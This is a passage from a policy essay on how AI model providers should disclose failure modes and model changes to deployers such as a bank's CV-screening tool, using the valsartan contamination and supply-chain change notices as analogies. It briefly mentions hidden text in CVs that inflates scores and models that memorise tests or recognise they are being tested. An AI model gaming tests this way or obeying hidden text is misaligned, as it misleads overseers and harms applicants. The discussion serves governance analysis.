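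Mathematical proofs also depend on ordinary software. FlashProve's developers checked the protocol with a proof assistant, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. A bank would probably want an independent security firm to review the code before relying on it.

### Choosing the right test

For a bank that can already send CVs to a model, the main benefit of these methods is certainty about which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A proof would expose the switch. It would also let a small recruitment agency rely on a test that someone else ran, and let an auditor use secret questions that the provider can't train on.

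None of this shows that the test was good. If an auditor checks a hiring model for bias by swapping common American names, the signed score will be genuine, but an Italian bank will learn very little from it about whether the model is biased against applicants from Naples. The proof would be equally valid if the model had memorised the questions or recognised that it was being tested. Running a test securely also doesn't make up for having too few cases, because the 3/*n* rule still applies.

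A provider could also run ten bias tests and publish the proof of only the best result. A public log would prevent this only if the provider had to register each test before running it. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only a single overall score, so the bank couldn't tell which CVs the model got wrong. The test's designers could add a breakdown by type of CV or group of applicants, but they would have to know which breakdowns matter.

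The same difficulty applies to the line of hidden text that raises an applicant's score. A provider that knows about this weakness could still pass a test of 30,000 ordinary CVs, with a valid proof for every one. The test would catch the weakness only if it included CVs with hidden text, and someone the provider has told about the weakness is most likely to think of including them.

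## Whether a reviewer's knowledge can replace the deployer's own

The person who learns of a model's weakness and thinks to test for it could work for the bank, or could be a regulator or auditor who reads the provider's files on the bank's behalf. Anyone who wants to keep those files from customers has to argue that review by a regulator or auditor is good enough. A drug contamination case that began in June 2018 is a good test of that argument. Regulators held a confidential file on an ingredient in blood-pressure tablets, and the companies that sold the tablets could see much less of it. For about six years, neither the regulators nor the companies noticed that the ingredient contained a probable carcinogen.

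### A cheaper way to make valsartan

Valsartan, one of a group of blood-pressure medicines called sartans, is off patent, and many companies make tablets from an active ingredient they buy from a specialist maker. One such maker, Zhejiang Huahai in China, approved a new process in November 2011. The company wanted to improve the process, raise the yield and lower costs, according to FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter to the company. The change introduced a solvent whose name FDA blacked out in the public copy of the letter. European regulators have since identified the solvent in the contaminated process as dimethylformamide (DMF).

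Part of the valsartan molecule is a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom, which chemists build with a reactive compound called an azide. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), a review by the European Medicines Agency, explains how this step could produce N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in people:

1. Some azide was left over once the ring had formed. Because it can turn into an explosive acid, the maker destroyed it with sodium nitrite and acid, which together form nitrous acid.
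2. Some of the DMF broke down into a compound called dimethylamine, or already contained it as an impurity.
3. The nitrous acid reacted with the dimethylamine to form NDMA.

The valsartan was still in the mixture at this point, so some of the NDMA stayed in the drug. Each chemical was used for a good reason, but combining them was dangerous. Huahai's valsartan contained about 60 parts per million of NDMA on average, 200 times the first limit the EMA later set.

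### What the file contained and who could read it

In Europe, Huahai's valsartan had a certificate of suitability, an alternative to the two-part master file. EDQM, a European body, assesses the maker's confidential information and issues the certificate, and medicine companies rely on it in their own applications. In *Prevention of Contamination with Nitrosamine Impurities*, Hirschlerová (2019), a senior Czech regulator, listed as a weakness of the system that both certificates and master files let the maker hide commercially confidential information from the medicine company, to a greater or lesser extent. A company could test the valsartan it received but might not know that the maker had used sodium nitrite.

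Regulators could see more than the companies, but their information was also incomplete. The files on sartans seldom identified sodium nitrite, or listed it as a raw material but omitted it from the process description, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* (2020). Some makers had added it when they scaled up production, which they could report as a minor change that received little scrutiny. Recycled solvents were another source of contamination. EMA notes that authorities don't generally assess solvent recovery because it isn't part of the process a maker declares.

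Even when a file contained the relevant facts, its assessors did not routinely ask whether nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, could form.

### A customer's test

On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. Each peak in such a test represents a substance, and this one turned out to be NDMA. Huahai had seen an unidentified peak in the same area in its own tests and dismissed it as noise. The FDA found at least one such peak even in the results for the batches Huahai had made in 2012 to validate its process.

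Huahai, by contrast, says in Newswire's *Update on Valsartan API* (2018) that it discovered the impurity itself while reviewing its manufacturing. In Reuters' *Toxin at heart of drug recall shows holes in medical safety net*, a Novartis spokesman said the company's generics arm, Sandoz, had spotted NDMA during intensive testing before buying more valsartan, but he would not name the supplier. The FDA's version is probably the most reliable, since its inspectors spent nearly two weeks at the factory that summer.

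Earlier inspections had missed the contamination. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reported that FDA inspectors recorded quality defects at Huahai in 2016 and 2017. The contaminated valsartan nevertheless stayed on sale. Philippe André, an independent auditor, inspected two Huahai facilities in August 2017 and found no critical concerns. He told Reuters that the company, the inspectors and the regulators had all failed.

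EMA learned of the problem on 25 June 2018 from notices that Huahai had sent to its customers (O'Donnell (2019), in *Incident Management*). Sandoz alone recalled valsartan in 23 countries, according to FiercePharma's *EMA recalls heart medicine valsartan made by Chinese firm*. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reports that the recalls later spread to two related medicines, losartan and irbesartan, from at least ten companies. By the end of January 2019, EDQM had suspended 11 certificates belonging to seven makers in China, India and Mexico.

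The added risk for each patient was small compared with the lifetime risk of cancer, which is about one in two. Pharmaceutical Technology reported an FDA estimate of one extra cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest dose daily for four years. EMA's worst-case estimate, which includes a second nitrosamine and longer exposure, was about 30 in 100,000 (Spinei, 2019, in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*).

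Central review was much more useful once regulators knew what to look for. EMA extended its investigation to four other sartans because their makers used the same kind of reaction. EDQM rechecked the certificates for all of them, and official laboratories developed and published test methods. A medicine company could not have done this, because it had no access to the processes of suppliers it didn't buy from.

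### The lessons-learnt exercise

European regulators began a review of their own performance in May 2019 and published the results in June 2020. Bioprocess Online (2020) counts 40 recommendations, on subjects from laboratory guidelines to communication with patients. Pharmaceutical Technology summarises those that concern makers and medicine companies, and reports that confidentiality between them can significantly hamper the scientific evaluation. The main proposals were:

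- Ingredient makers should find it easier to tell medicine companies how impurities might form, so that the companies can take full responsibility for their products.
- The two sides should strengthen their quality agreements, the contracts that divide up quality work, and medicine companies should audit makers in detail.
- Medicine companies should produce and submit their own information on impurities, even where the maker has a certificate or a master file.
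- Regulators should reconsider which process changes count as minor.

The group also wanted ingredient makers to collect information on how they developed their processes and report it at inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson*.

EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020) shows that industry was divided. AESGP, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, was the most doubtful. It feared that asking an ingredient maker to give the same information to EDQM and to its customers would defeat the purpose of the certificate. It argued that a medicine company "needs to be able to rely fully on the API supplier" (the ingredient maker).

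Medicines for Europe, which represents generics companies, wanted regulators to define exactly what information about impurities, materials and the process the maker must give the medicine company. It thought a general recommendation would lead different pairs of companies to interpret the duty differently. But it opposed putting detailed information about the ingredient into the medicine company's own application, because this would undermine the confidentiality of the master file. EFPIA, the association of research-based drug companies, said it would welcome a legal mechanism that made certificate holders give their customers more information.

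Medicines for Europe's comment is the most useful for AI because it comes from drug companies with long experience of a generally worded duty, and they asked for a specific list. The duty in Article 53 of the AI Act to explain a model's capabilities and limitations is also worded generally, and the Model Documentation Form has no section for failure modes.

### Responsible for a file it cannot read

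The medicine company remains responsible for its product even if confidentiality keeps it from reading the maker's file. EMA said this explicitly in 2019, according to *Nitrosamine contamination*, a summary of its instructions on a website about manufacturing standards. The company must make sure it has access to the maker's information on nitrosamines and possible cross-contamination, and quality agreements are supposed to provide it.

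EMA's *Questions and answers for marketing authorisation holders/applicants on the CHMP Opinion* (2025) contains the current version of the rule. The medicine company must ensure that the ingredient's maker carries out a robust evaluation of the risk, including when the maker uses a certificate or master file. In May 2024 EMA clarified its answer on each company's responsibilities, noting that one ingredient may go into several medicines with different formulations, and that a particular tablet may need a purer version than the official standard requires. Only the medicine company knows enough about its tablet to ask for the purer version.

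A quality agreement is a reasonable solution if the maker is willing to cooperate and knows about the risk. Otherwise, the company may be unable to enforce its right to information, or the information may not exist. AESGP's comments describe how some makers hinder checks by limiting the length of audits, keeping auditors away from certain documents or parts of the factory, and refusing audits by customers that buy small quantities. Some charge for audits, and AESGP gives £5,000 as an example. A foundation model provider would probably treat a recruitment agency with ten staff in a similar way.

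The AI Act puts the bank in a similar position. As the system provider, it is responsible for its CV-screening tool even if the model provider has explained very little, and the written agreement under Article 25(4) has to serve the same purpose as a quality agreement. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) reports that regulators had addressed most of the 40 recommendations by April 2025, so the drug industry needed years to work out the details even after a scandal.

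### Secrecy or a lack of foresight

The evidence that the closed file was to blame for all this is fairly weak. Even if medicine companies had been able to read the whole file, someone would still have had to recognise the dangerous reaction, and the regulators' own chemists didn't. Neuland Labs, another ingredient maker, writes that Huahai patented the production method in 2014. If so, chemists at any of Huahai's customers could have read about it, although they may not have known that their own deliveries were made that way.

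According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Tackling serious impurities*, the regulators' lessons-learnt group concluded that the underlying problem was inadequate control of impurities. EFPIA similarly blamed a manufacturer that was unaware of the risk. Unlike Takata, Huahai doesn't seem to have hidden a danger it understood.

FDA and Huahai disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the NDMA contamination of its valsartan. Huahai argued that predicting NDMA required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". FDA replied that common practice can fall short of the legal standard. However, Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* notes that the agency's leadership had earlier taken a more forgiving view. At a 2019 meeting, an industry speaker said that the international guideline on such impurities explicitly covers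 nitrosamines (Ogilvie, 2019, in *ICH M7 Principles*). The final version of that guideline came out after Huahai had changed its process, but chemists had known for decades that nitrous acid and amines can form nitrosamines.

Secrecy probably made things worse. The unexplained peak stayed inside Huahai for years, and a customer that had seen it might have asked what it was. Secrecy probably also slowed the response. When EMA asked companies that sold candesartan, another sartan, to assess the risk, many sent only what their suppliers had written. Of the 34 companies that answered about valsartan, 11 supplied NDMA measurements for their finished products.

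The case is stronger evidence against relying on a reviewer alone. A medicine company that believes the regulator has checked an ingredient has less reason to check it too, and AESGP's comment suggests that some companies thought the system was meant to work this way. But the regulator depends on the ingredient's maker to describe its process fully. Spinei reports that when inspectors visited ingredient factories after the contamination, companies sometimes did not give them all the documents they requested.

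A central reviewer needs to know about the finished product even when judging an impurity, which should be an easy problem because a carcinogen is harmful in anyone's tablets. EMA calculated the same safe daily intake of NDMA for every sartan, 96 billionths of a gram. The highest daily dose is 320 milligrams for valsartan and 32 for candesartan, so the candesartan ingredient could contain ten times the concentration of NDMA for the same risk.

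Hirschlerová describes another case, in which nitrosamines formed when a company heat-sealed its tablet packs. They came from chemicals in the foil's printing ink and primer, not from the ingredient, so nobody who read only the ingredient maker's file could have predicted them. In November 2020 EMA moved its limits for sartans from the ingredient to the finished product.

The harm a model's weakness causes depends much more on the use than the harm an impurity causes does. A tendency to skip details may be harmless in a tool that summarises news but unlawful in one that ranks job applicants.

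### Long CVs and older applicants

Suppose a model often overlooks facts in the middle of documents longer than three pages. The provider knows this from its tests but thinks it is minor, because most customers send short texts. A bank that uses the model to screen job applicants knows that those over 50 tend to send long CVs, with much of their experience in the middle. Its screening tool will therefore underrate older applicants, which could amount to age discrimination.

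As with the nitrous acid and the dimethylamine, neither fact looks dangerous alone. Who could put them together depends on the disclosure channel:

| Channel | Who could foresee the failure | How they might still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Any bank or recruitment agency, and outside researchers | The provider describes the weakness too vaguely |
| Contract with the customer | The bank | Nobody at the bank connects long CVs with age |
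| Regulator only | An official who reads both the provider's file and the bank's | The bank's file says nothing about the length of CVs |
| Neutral auditor | An auditor who knows the weakness and understands recruitment | The auditor examines the model without asking how customers use it |
| Testing alone | The bank, if it tests real CVs from applicants of different ages | The bank changes only the date of birth, so the CVs stay the same length |

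The last row is the most worrying, because changing one personal detail on otherwise identical CVs is a common way to test for bias. The tool would pass this test, and the bank would have seemingly good evidence that the tool treats older applicants fairly. If the provider disclosed even one sentence about long documents, the bank would know to test real CVs as well.

A regulator would need the bank's file to make the connection. No authority reviews hiring tools before launch, and even if one did, the bank would have no reason to record CV length by applicants' age unless it already suspected a problem. Sodium nitrite was similarly missing from many drug files.

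An auditor could do better by passing on a short warning, as METR did about Anthropic's monitoring. A warning that the model is unreliable on long documents would be enough for the bank. But an auditor who doesn't know how customers use the model can't tell which weaknesses matter to them, so it is safest to pass on all the significant ones. The bank would then get most of what it would under a contract.

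Sending the provider's knowledge to its customers is also far easier than the reverse. The provider can describe the weakness once, in a paragraph that every customer can use. A reviewer who tried to make the same connections centrally would have to study thousands of tools and the people who use them. This is the strongest reason to give limitations and failure modes to the firm that builds the tool. It doesn't apply to working attacks, which the bank can leave to a neutral tester.

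If the provider has never tested long documents, the bank cannot get advance warning through any channel. The first sign would probably be an odd result, such as experienced applicants repeatedly getting low scores, which a recruiter might notice. The bank would need a contract that obliges the provider to investigate and, ideally, to share the provider's own unexplained results.

The provider's explanation could still be wrong. Huahai investigated and concluded that NDMA affected only one of its processes for making valsartan. FDA then tested samples and found NDMA in batches from another process, which didn't use the suspect solvent. A regulator or auditor with access to the model could check the provider's explanation in the same way. The bank could hardly do so by submitting more CVs to the model.

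## Whether a disclosure channel can keep up with changing models

The valsartan contamination began when a supplier changed a process its customers already relied on, and a model provider can similarly change a model that a bank relies on. Whatever the bank has learned about the model from a contract, an auditor or its own tests applies to one version running in one way. It may stop being true when the provider replaces that version or changes the software around it, so the provider also has to report changes through the disclosure channel, ideally early enough for the bank to test again.

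### Notice of changes to drugs, car parts and chips

In the US, a supplier that changes information in its drug master file must notify in writing every customer authorised to use that information. Section 314.420 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires this but doesn't specify how many days' notice to give. FDA's guideline recommends notice "well before making the change" so that the drug company can amend its own application. Neither text specifies how much the notice must reveal, so a drug company may learn that a step has changed without learning what the new step is.

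The supplier can send these notices because it has to keep a complete list of the companies that may use its file. When it amends the file, it should also name each company whose application relies on the changed part. A model provider that doesn't know which customers use its model for hiring has no such list.

Car companies want to approve changes to parts before suppliers make them. The car seat maker Adient, in its *Global Supplier Standards Manual* (2023), requires suppliers to submit a request at least 180 days before a planned change. If Adient's staff accept the idea, the supplier submits evidence, such as measurements and material tests, that the changed part still meets its specification. The industry calls this the production part approval process. The supplier can go ahead only after Adient approves both the evidence and the request, and it labels the first shipment so that Adient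 can identify the new parts. A supplier that skips these steps can lose the chance to win new business.

In its *Supplier Change Management Guidebook* (2025), Astemo, another car-parts maker, asks its suppliers for six months' notice of changes, including changes to the software in parts and even changes that stay within the specification. Astemo blames poor change management for 83% of the serious quality problems its suppliers caused in the 2022 to 2024 financial years. One cause it lists is "silent change", when a supplier alters a material or process without telling Astemo, but the figure also covers weak testing and missing records. Astemo doesn't say how many problems it counted.

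Chip makers, like model providers, sell one product to many customers, but they keep more control over changes. Altera's *Quality Policies* commit it to at least 90 days' notice of a product or process change, and Altera treats a customer's silence after that period as acceptance. When Altera discontinues a chip, customers have six months to place final orders and 12 months to receive them. Those periods match JEDEC's *Product Discontinuance* (2011), an industry standard that also requires the supplier to help customers find an alternative. Z2Data, which sells supply-chain software, suggests from its own database that many change notices fall short of the industry standard.

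ZVEI's *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2021), a German guideline for chips used in cars, probably has the most useful scheme for AI. It sets the amount of testing by how far the effects of a change could spread. If a change could affect only the chip, the chip maker does the testing, and the whole process should take about 12 weeks. If it could affect how the customer mounts the chip on a circuit board, the customer may have to test too, and the total rises to 20 weeks. A change that could alter the finished product, such as a brake controller, has no fixed period because the time depends on the product. If the customer rejects the change, the chip maker decides whether to cancel it or stop selling the chip.

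### New models and retired ones

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a car supplier's six-month notice period would span about 15 releases. But a bank has to act when the model it uses is retired, not when a new one is released and the old one stays available.

Providers usually offer version pinning, which lets customers choose a dated version of a model. For example, "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" is a fixed version, while "gpt-5-mini" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer one. OpenAI will shut down the dated version on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked where the alias would point afterwards and whether moving to it was safe. The alias would be a poor choice for a high-risk tool, because OpenAI could change the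 model behind it without changing the name. Google also offers aliases. When it introduced names ending in "latest" in September 2025, it promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind them.

OpenAI emails affected customers before it shuts a model down. On 2 June 2026, it announced that one image model would shut down on 1 December, and its *Deprecations* page records a 20 July notice for audio models that will shut down on 20 January 2027. Both notices gave customers about six months. For another set of older models, OpenAI gave three to six months' notice, according to its email as posted in *Deprecation notice*.

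Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. An older copy of the page gave six months for publicly released models, so the notice period now seems much shorter.

| Supplier | What it announces | Notice | Who decides if a customer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a US drug master file | A change to the file | "Well before" the change | The supplier |
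| Suppliers to Adient and Astemo | A change to a part or process | About six months | The customer |
| Chip makers | A change to a chip or process | 90 days at Altera, 10 to 20 weeks or more under ZVEI's guideline | The supplier, under ZVEI's guideline |
| Chip makers | The end of a product | 6 months for last orders, 12 for last deliveries | The supplier |
| OpenAI | The end of a model | Six months in two recent cases | OpenAI |
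| Anthropic | The end of a model | At least 60 days | Anthropic |

A bank that rents a model through a cloud host has to check the host's upgrade and retirement dates as well as the provider's. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft planned to start upgrading some customers' GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. An automatic upgrade keeps a CV-screening tool running, but on a model the bank may never have tested. Getting an error instead is more inconvenient but probably safer. Users of the automation service Make got errors when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after its release, as Make had warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*.

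These lifespans are short for a regulated product. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is retired, so a bank that built its tool on that version at launch will lose access to the model about a year before the high-risk duties begin. Providers do have a reason to retire models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves.

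### Different behaviour under the same name

Pinning a model fixes its weights but not necessarily its safety filters or the software that runs it. If a provider tightened its filter against chemical weapons, the bank's tool might start refusing CVs from industrial chemists even though the model's name and weights had not changed. A host can also change the output, for example by adding a watermark, as IONOS planned to do this month.

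In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, although the model names hadn't changed. According to the company's account, one fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, and this share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said its evaluations hadn't caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

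The percentages show how many requests went to the wrong servers, which is easier to measure than how much worse the answers were. They also suggest that such a fault is hard for a customer to notice. A bank that ran 300 test CVs a night in early August would have expected two or three to be misrouted, and might have seen nothing odd in the results.

Differences between hosts are better measured. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the original weights and found that eleven gave measurably different answers. It compared the hosts at one time and didn't track them over months. The most useful evidence for a bank would be regular public measurements of how a leading closed model's answers to hiring questions change while its name stays the same, but there seem to be none.

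### What regulators ask for

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to keep their documentation up to date. A bank that rereads the documentation may find that something has changed, but the article sets no notice period and doesn't require the provider to tell existing customers or keep an old version running.

In its August discussion paper, FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model. Covington reports that FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and change notices with their suppliers now.

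In 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud company's model. A bank could run such a test on a fixed set of CVs. To avoid constant false alarms, the bank would first have to measure how much the scores vary from night to night when nothing has changed. Nightly tests would catch a large change quickly but could easily miss the early weeks of a fault like Anthropic's.

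Device makers already have to retest after a design change. Lenz points out that a generative device may change continuously, or drift in performance, without a separate modification that would trigger a retest. FDA is therefore also considering regular retesting. For deliberate changes, Arnold & Porter describes options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

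One option between the two is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer's original application describes future changes and the tests for them. If FDA accepts the plan and the manufacturer follows it exactly, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Mondaq). The plans suit AI devices that their makers keep improving after release, but *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) found that under 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had a reported update by retraining.

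Such plans are poorly suited to foundation models. Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems may be hard to specify in advance. A device maker can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet, and the supplier may not know how the new model will differ until training ends.

A plan could instead set the tests in advance. FDA's paper suggests testing the changed device on the same capabilities as in the original review, with the original results as the baseline. An Innolitics author has compared these plans to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This seems workable for an ordinary update, but it only covers weaknesses that somebody foresaw when writing the plan, and a new model may fail in ways the old one didn't.

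The AI Act allows something similar. A change counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, only if the system provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank could therefore plan in the first assessment to replace its model, and list the tests a new version must pass. But the bank assesses its own tool, so it wouldn't get an authority's approval for the plan in advance. A vague plan to "update the model as needed" would defeat the purpose of the rule, and an authority might well reject it later.

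Retiring a model could also end the grace period for tools already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, because that period lasts only while a tool's design stays the same. If switching to a new model counts as a significant design change, the bank may have to comply in full by the time the supplier shuts down the old one.

### One update to the CV-screening tool

Suppose the bank's model provider announces a new version and says it will retire the old one. A useful change notice would state:

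- the last day of the old version, including on each cloud host
- whether the provider changed the weights, the safety filters, the serving software or several of these
- the results of the same hiring tests on both versions, by group of applicants and length of CV
- which known failure modes are fixed, unchanged or new
- which assumptions of use no longer hold
- how far the effects could spread, and which tests the bank should repeat

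The provider can write all of this without revealing how it trained the new model. For example, it could say that it added more Italian text but keep the sources and amounts confidential.

The bank would run its stored CVs through both versions while both are available, and save the old version's answers because it can't produce them after the shutdown. Suppose the new version extracts the facts correctly from 96% of CVs, up from 94%, but from only 85% of CVs longer than three pages, down from 90%. The tool has become more accurate on average but less fair to older applicants, who tend to have longer CVs. The bank might be able to fix this by splitting long CVs into sections, but it would then have to test the tool again. It would also rerun its tests for hidden text, and let recruiters use the new version in parallel for a few weeks without acting on its scores.

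The bank needs 12 weeks if the first tests take two weeks, repairs four, the parallel run four and the compliance team's review two. That fits easily into six months but not 60 days. The bank could save time by preparing its test set in advance, although it can't do much to shorten a recruitment round.

Today the provider decides whether the old version stays available. A customer veto like Adient's wouldn't work for a model with thousands of customers, because a single objector could keep an old version running indefinitely. The chip industry's compromise is more realistic. The provider would still decide, but would guarantee customers with high-risk tools at least six months when both versions run. The contract could also let a bank buy a few more months if it shows that the new version does worse for a group of applicants. Placing the model with an outside host could help if the provider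 refused, though few customers could arrange that. A bank without a tested replacement by the shutdown date should have recruiters read the CVs themselves.

Urgent safety fixes need a different rule, because six months' warning of a new filter would also warn attackers. Adient asks for notice of emergency changes "as soon as possible". On the day it changes a filter, a model provider could tell customers about the change and which kinds of text the model may now refuse. The bank could then look for chemists among the CVs the tool had stopped processing.

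### A fault that one customer finds

Some faults are too rare for one customer to notice. Suppose a model garbles one CV in 2,000 because of an unusual layout. A recruitment agency with 500 applicants a year has about a 22% chance of receiving at least one such CV in a year. Forty agencies of that size would together receive about ten a year, enough for somebody to see a pattern if all the reports went to the same place.

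The model provider is the obvious place to report a fault, since it can reproduce the fault and contact its other customers. But it can also overlook a pattern in the reports. In 2025 Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and it opened its investigation only late in the month. Reports from businesses would be easier to use if they included the model version, the host, the time and a test CV that reproduces the problem without a real applicant's data.

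In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI security ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They were concerned with threats such as theft and attacks, so their ranking supports sharing news of a hidden-text attack more strongly than news of a misread layout.

Each side has a reason not to report faults. A bank that reports age bias may worry that rejected applicants' lawyers will obtain the report, and a provider may not want 2,000 customers to hear about a fault that only one has found. The interface agreement could require the provider to pass each report on to its other customers without naming the bank, and a neutral body could receive a copy and check that the provider warned them.

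The provider would send the warning to every registered customer on an affected version. But a bank that has pinned its CV-screening tool to one version of the model may find that the provider has fixed the fault only in a newer one. The bank then has to choose between a model with a known fault and one it hasn't finished testing. If the fault affects only long CVs, recruiters can read those themselves until the tests are done, but if it affects every applicant over 50, the bank should probably switch the tool off.

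## Why a model provider would take part

A bank deciding whether to switch off its tool needs the model provider's help, but so far little obliges the provider to give it. Suppliers of drug ingredients, car parts and chip designs share information largely because they would lose sales if they didn't. Model providers have much less to lose, at least from high-risk uses, and the law lets them avoid some legal duties entirely.

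### What a supplier loses by refusing

An ingredient maker can't sell ingredients for approved medicines unless it discloses its process to the regulator, and a master file lets it do that without revealing the process to the drug company. The ingredient maker also tends to keep that customer, because a drug company usually has to go back to the regulator before it can switch suppliers.

Car makers' size gives them leverage over suppliers. A maker of brake controllers may have only a handful of customers, and losing one could close a factory. Adient, for example, can exclude a supplier from new business for changing a part without approval. But Takata responded to the same pressure by falsifying its test reports, since accurate ones could have lost it sales.

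A chip designer needs less pushing to explain how its circuit blocks behave, because the documentation is part of the product. Companies such as Arm earn licence fees and usually a royalty on each chip sold. If a customer can't connect a block, or show that it is safe enough for a car, the customer won't put it in a chip and the designer earns no royalties.

Model providers also write thorough instructions for connecting software to their models, for much the same reason. But a developer can get a CV tool running without knowing how the model treats older applicants, so the provider can make the sale without providing that information.

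No regulator has to approve a hiring tool before it is sold. In medicine, FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary, so a device could presumably win approval without one. FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that model developers have limited incentive to disclose, and a provider that filed today would be doing so for a market that barely exists.

Providers earn very little from hiring tools. If the bank screens 30,000 CVs a year, each request uses 3,000 tokens, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens, the bank would pay $450 a year. A recruitment agency with 500 applicants would pay $7.50. An hour of a provider's lawyer would cost more than either, so this revenue alone doesn't justify answering detailed questions about the tool.

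The bank may still have some influence, because it probably spends far more with the same provider on coding tools and office assistants than on the hiring tool. It could make documentation for the hiring tool a condition of the larger contract. Customers also have more influence when many of them want the same document, which is probably why OpenAI and Anthropic already offer SOC 2 security reports. The leading providers don't appear to publish how much of their revenue comes from high-risk uses, so it is hard to say how many customers would have to ask.

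The Foundation Model Transparency Index weakly supports the idea that depending on business customers makes a company more open. Its three highest scorers all sell to businesses, but so does Mistral, which scored near the bottom.

A provider that sells its own hiring tool has a reason to withhold information. Its product team can read the model's full test results, while a rival building on the same model can't, so the provider would give up an advantage by sharing the results.

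### Ruling out high-risk use

A provider can also try to exclude high-risk uses. Article 25(2) of the AI Act makes an exception for a company that "has clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk. As the exception is worded on the European Commission's page, the company needs only a sentence in its terms and does not have to check whether customers obey it. An employer who ignores the notice and uses a chatbot to rank applicants has no right under that paragraph to the chatbot company's help.

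Article 25(4), which covers model suppliers, has no such exception, and Schnurr thinks its mandatory wording means that the two firms can't waive the duty once it applies. His proposed opt-out for suppliers that haven't knowingly accepted high-risk use therefore relies on the exclusion of that use as evidence that the supplier never made a contract for a high-risk system, though a court might not agree.

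The large providers' terms don't seem to go that far. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review, and Google had a similar rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy required human review and disclosure of AI use for certain consumer-facing high-risk uses. All three appear to allow a CV tool that leaves the decision to a recruiter, though the terms may have changed since.

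Such conditions probably fall short of the clear exclusion that Article 25(2) requires. On Schnurr's test, they could count against the provider, because a company that sets rules for using its model in hiring evidently expects some customers to use it that way. Excluding such uses completely would be legally safer for the provider, but it would turn away customers who also pay the provider for other things.

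A rule that depends on what the model provider knew might discourage a cautious provider from asking what its customers are building. If the bank registered its tool with the provider, the provider could warn it much more easily, but the registration would also prove that the provider knew about the high-risk use. The authorities could reduce this problem by presuming knowledge when a provider offers its model to banks or recruitment agencies and never asks how they will use it.

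An exclusion also does not remove the provider's duty under Article 53 to give model documentation to firms that build AI systems on its model, whether or not those systems are high-risk.

### How far voluntary promises go

Published safety policies offer some evidence of what AI companies will promise without being required to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

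One criterion concerned sharing information with governments and other AI companies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90% for firm commitments about what they would share and with whom. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Low scorers typically wrote that they "may" share something, or mentioned outside bodies only as sources of advice.

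Despite its low score, OpenAI scored 75% on a separate criterion for telling the public about risks. It made firmer promises about publishing results than about sending information to particular recipients. Neither score directly measures what companies tell customers, and both reflect written commitments, which can differ from practice.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company copying the best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests many companies could promise more than they do. But companies can withdraw their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to say it "may notify" them. A bank that relied on a provider's voluntary promise to share failure modes would run the risk that the provider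 might drop or weaken it.

### What the law can force

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, which is a far stronger reason to cooperate than a bank's $450.

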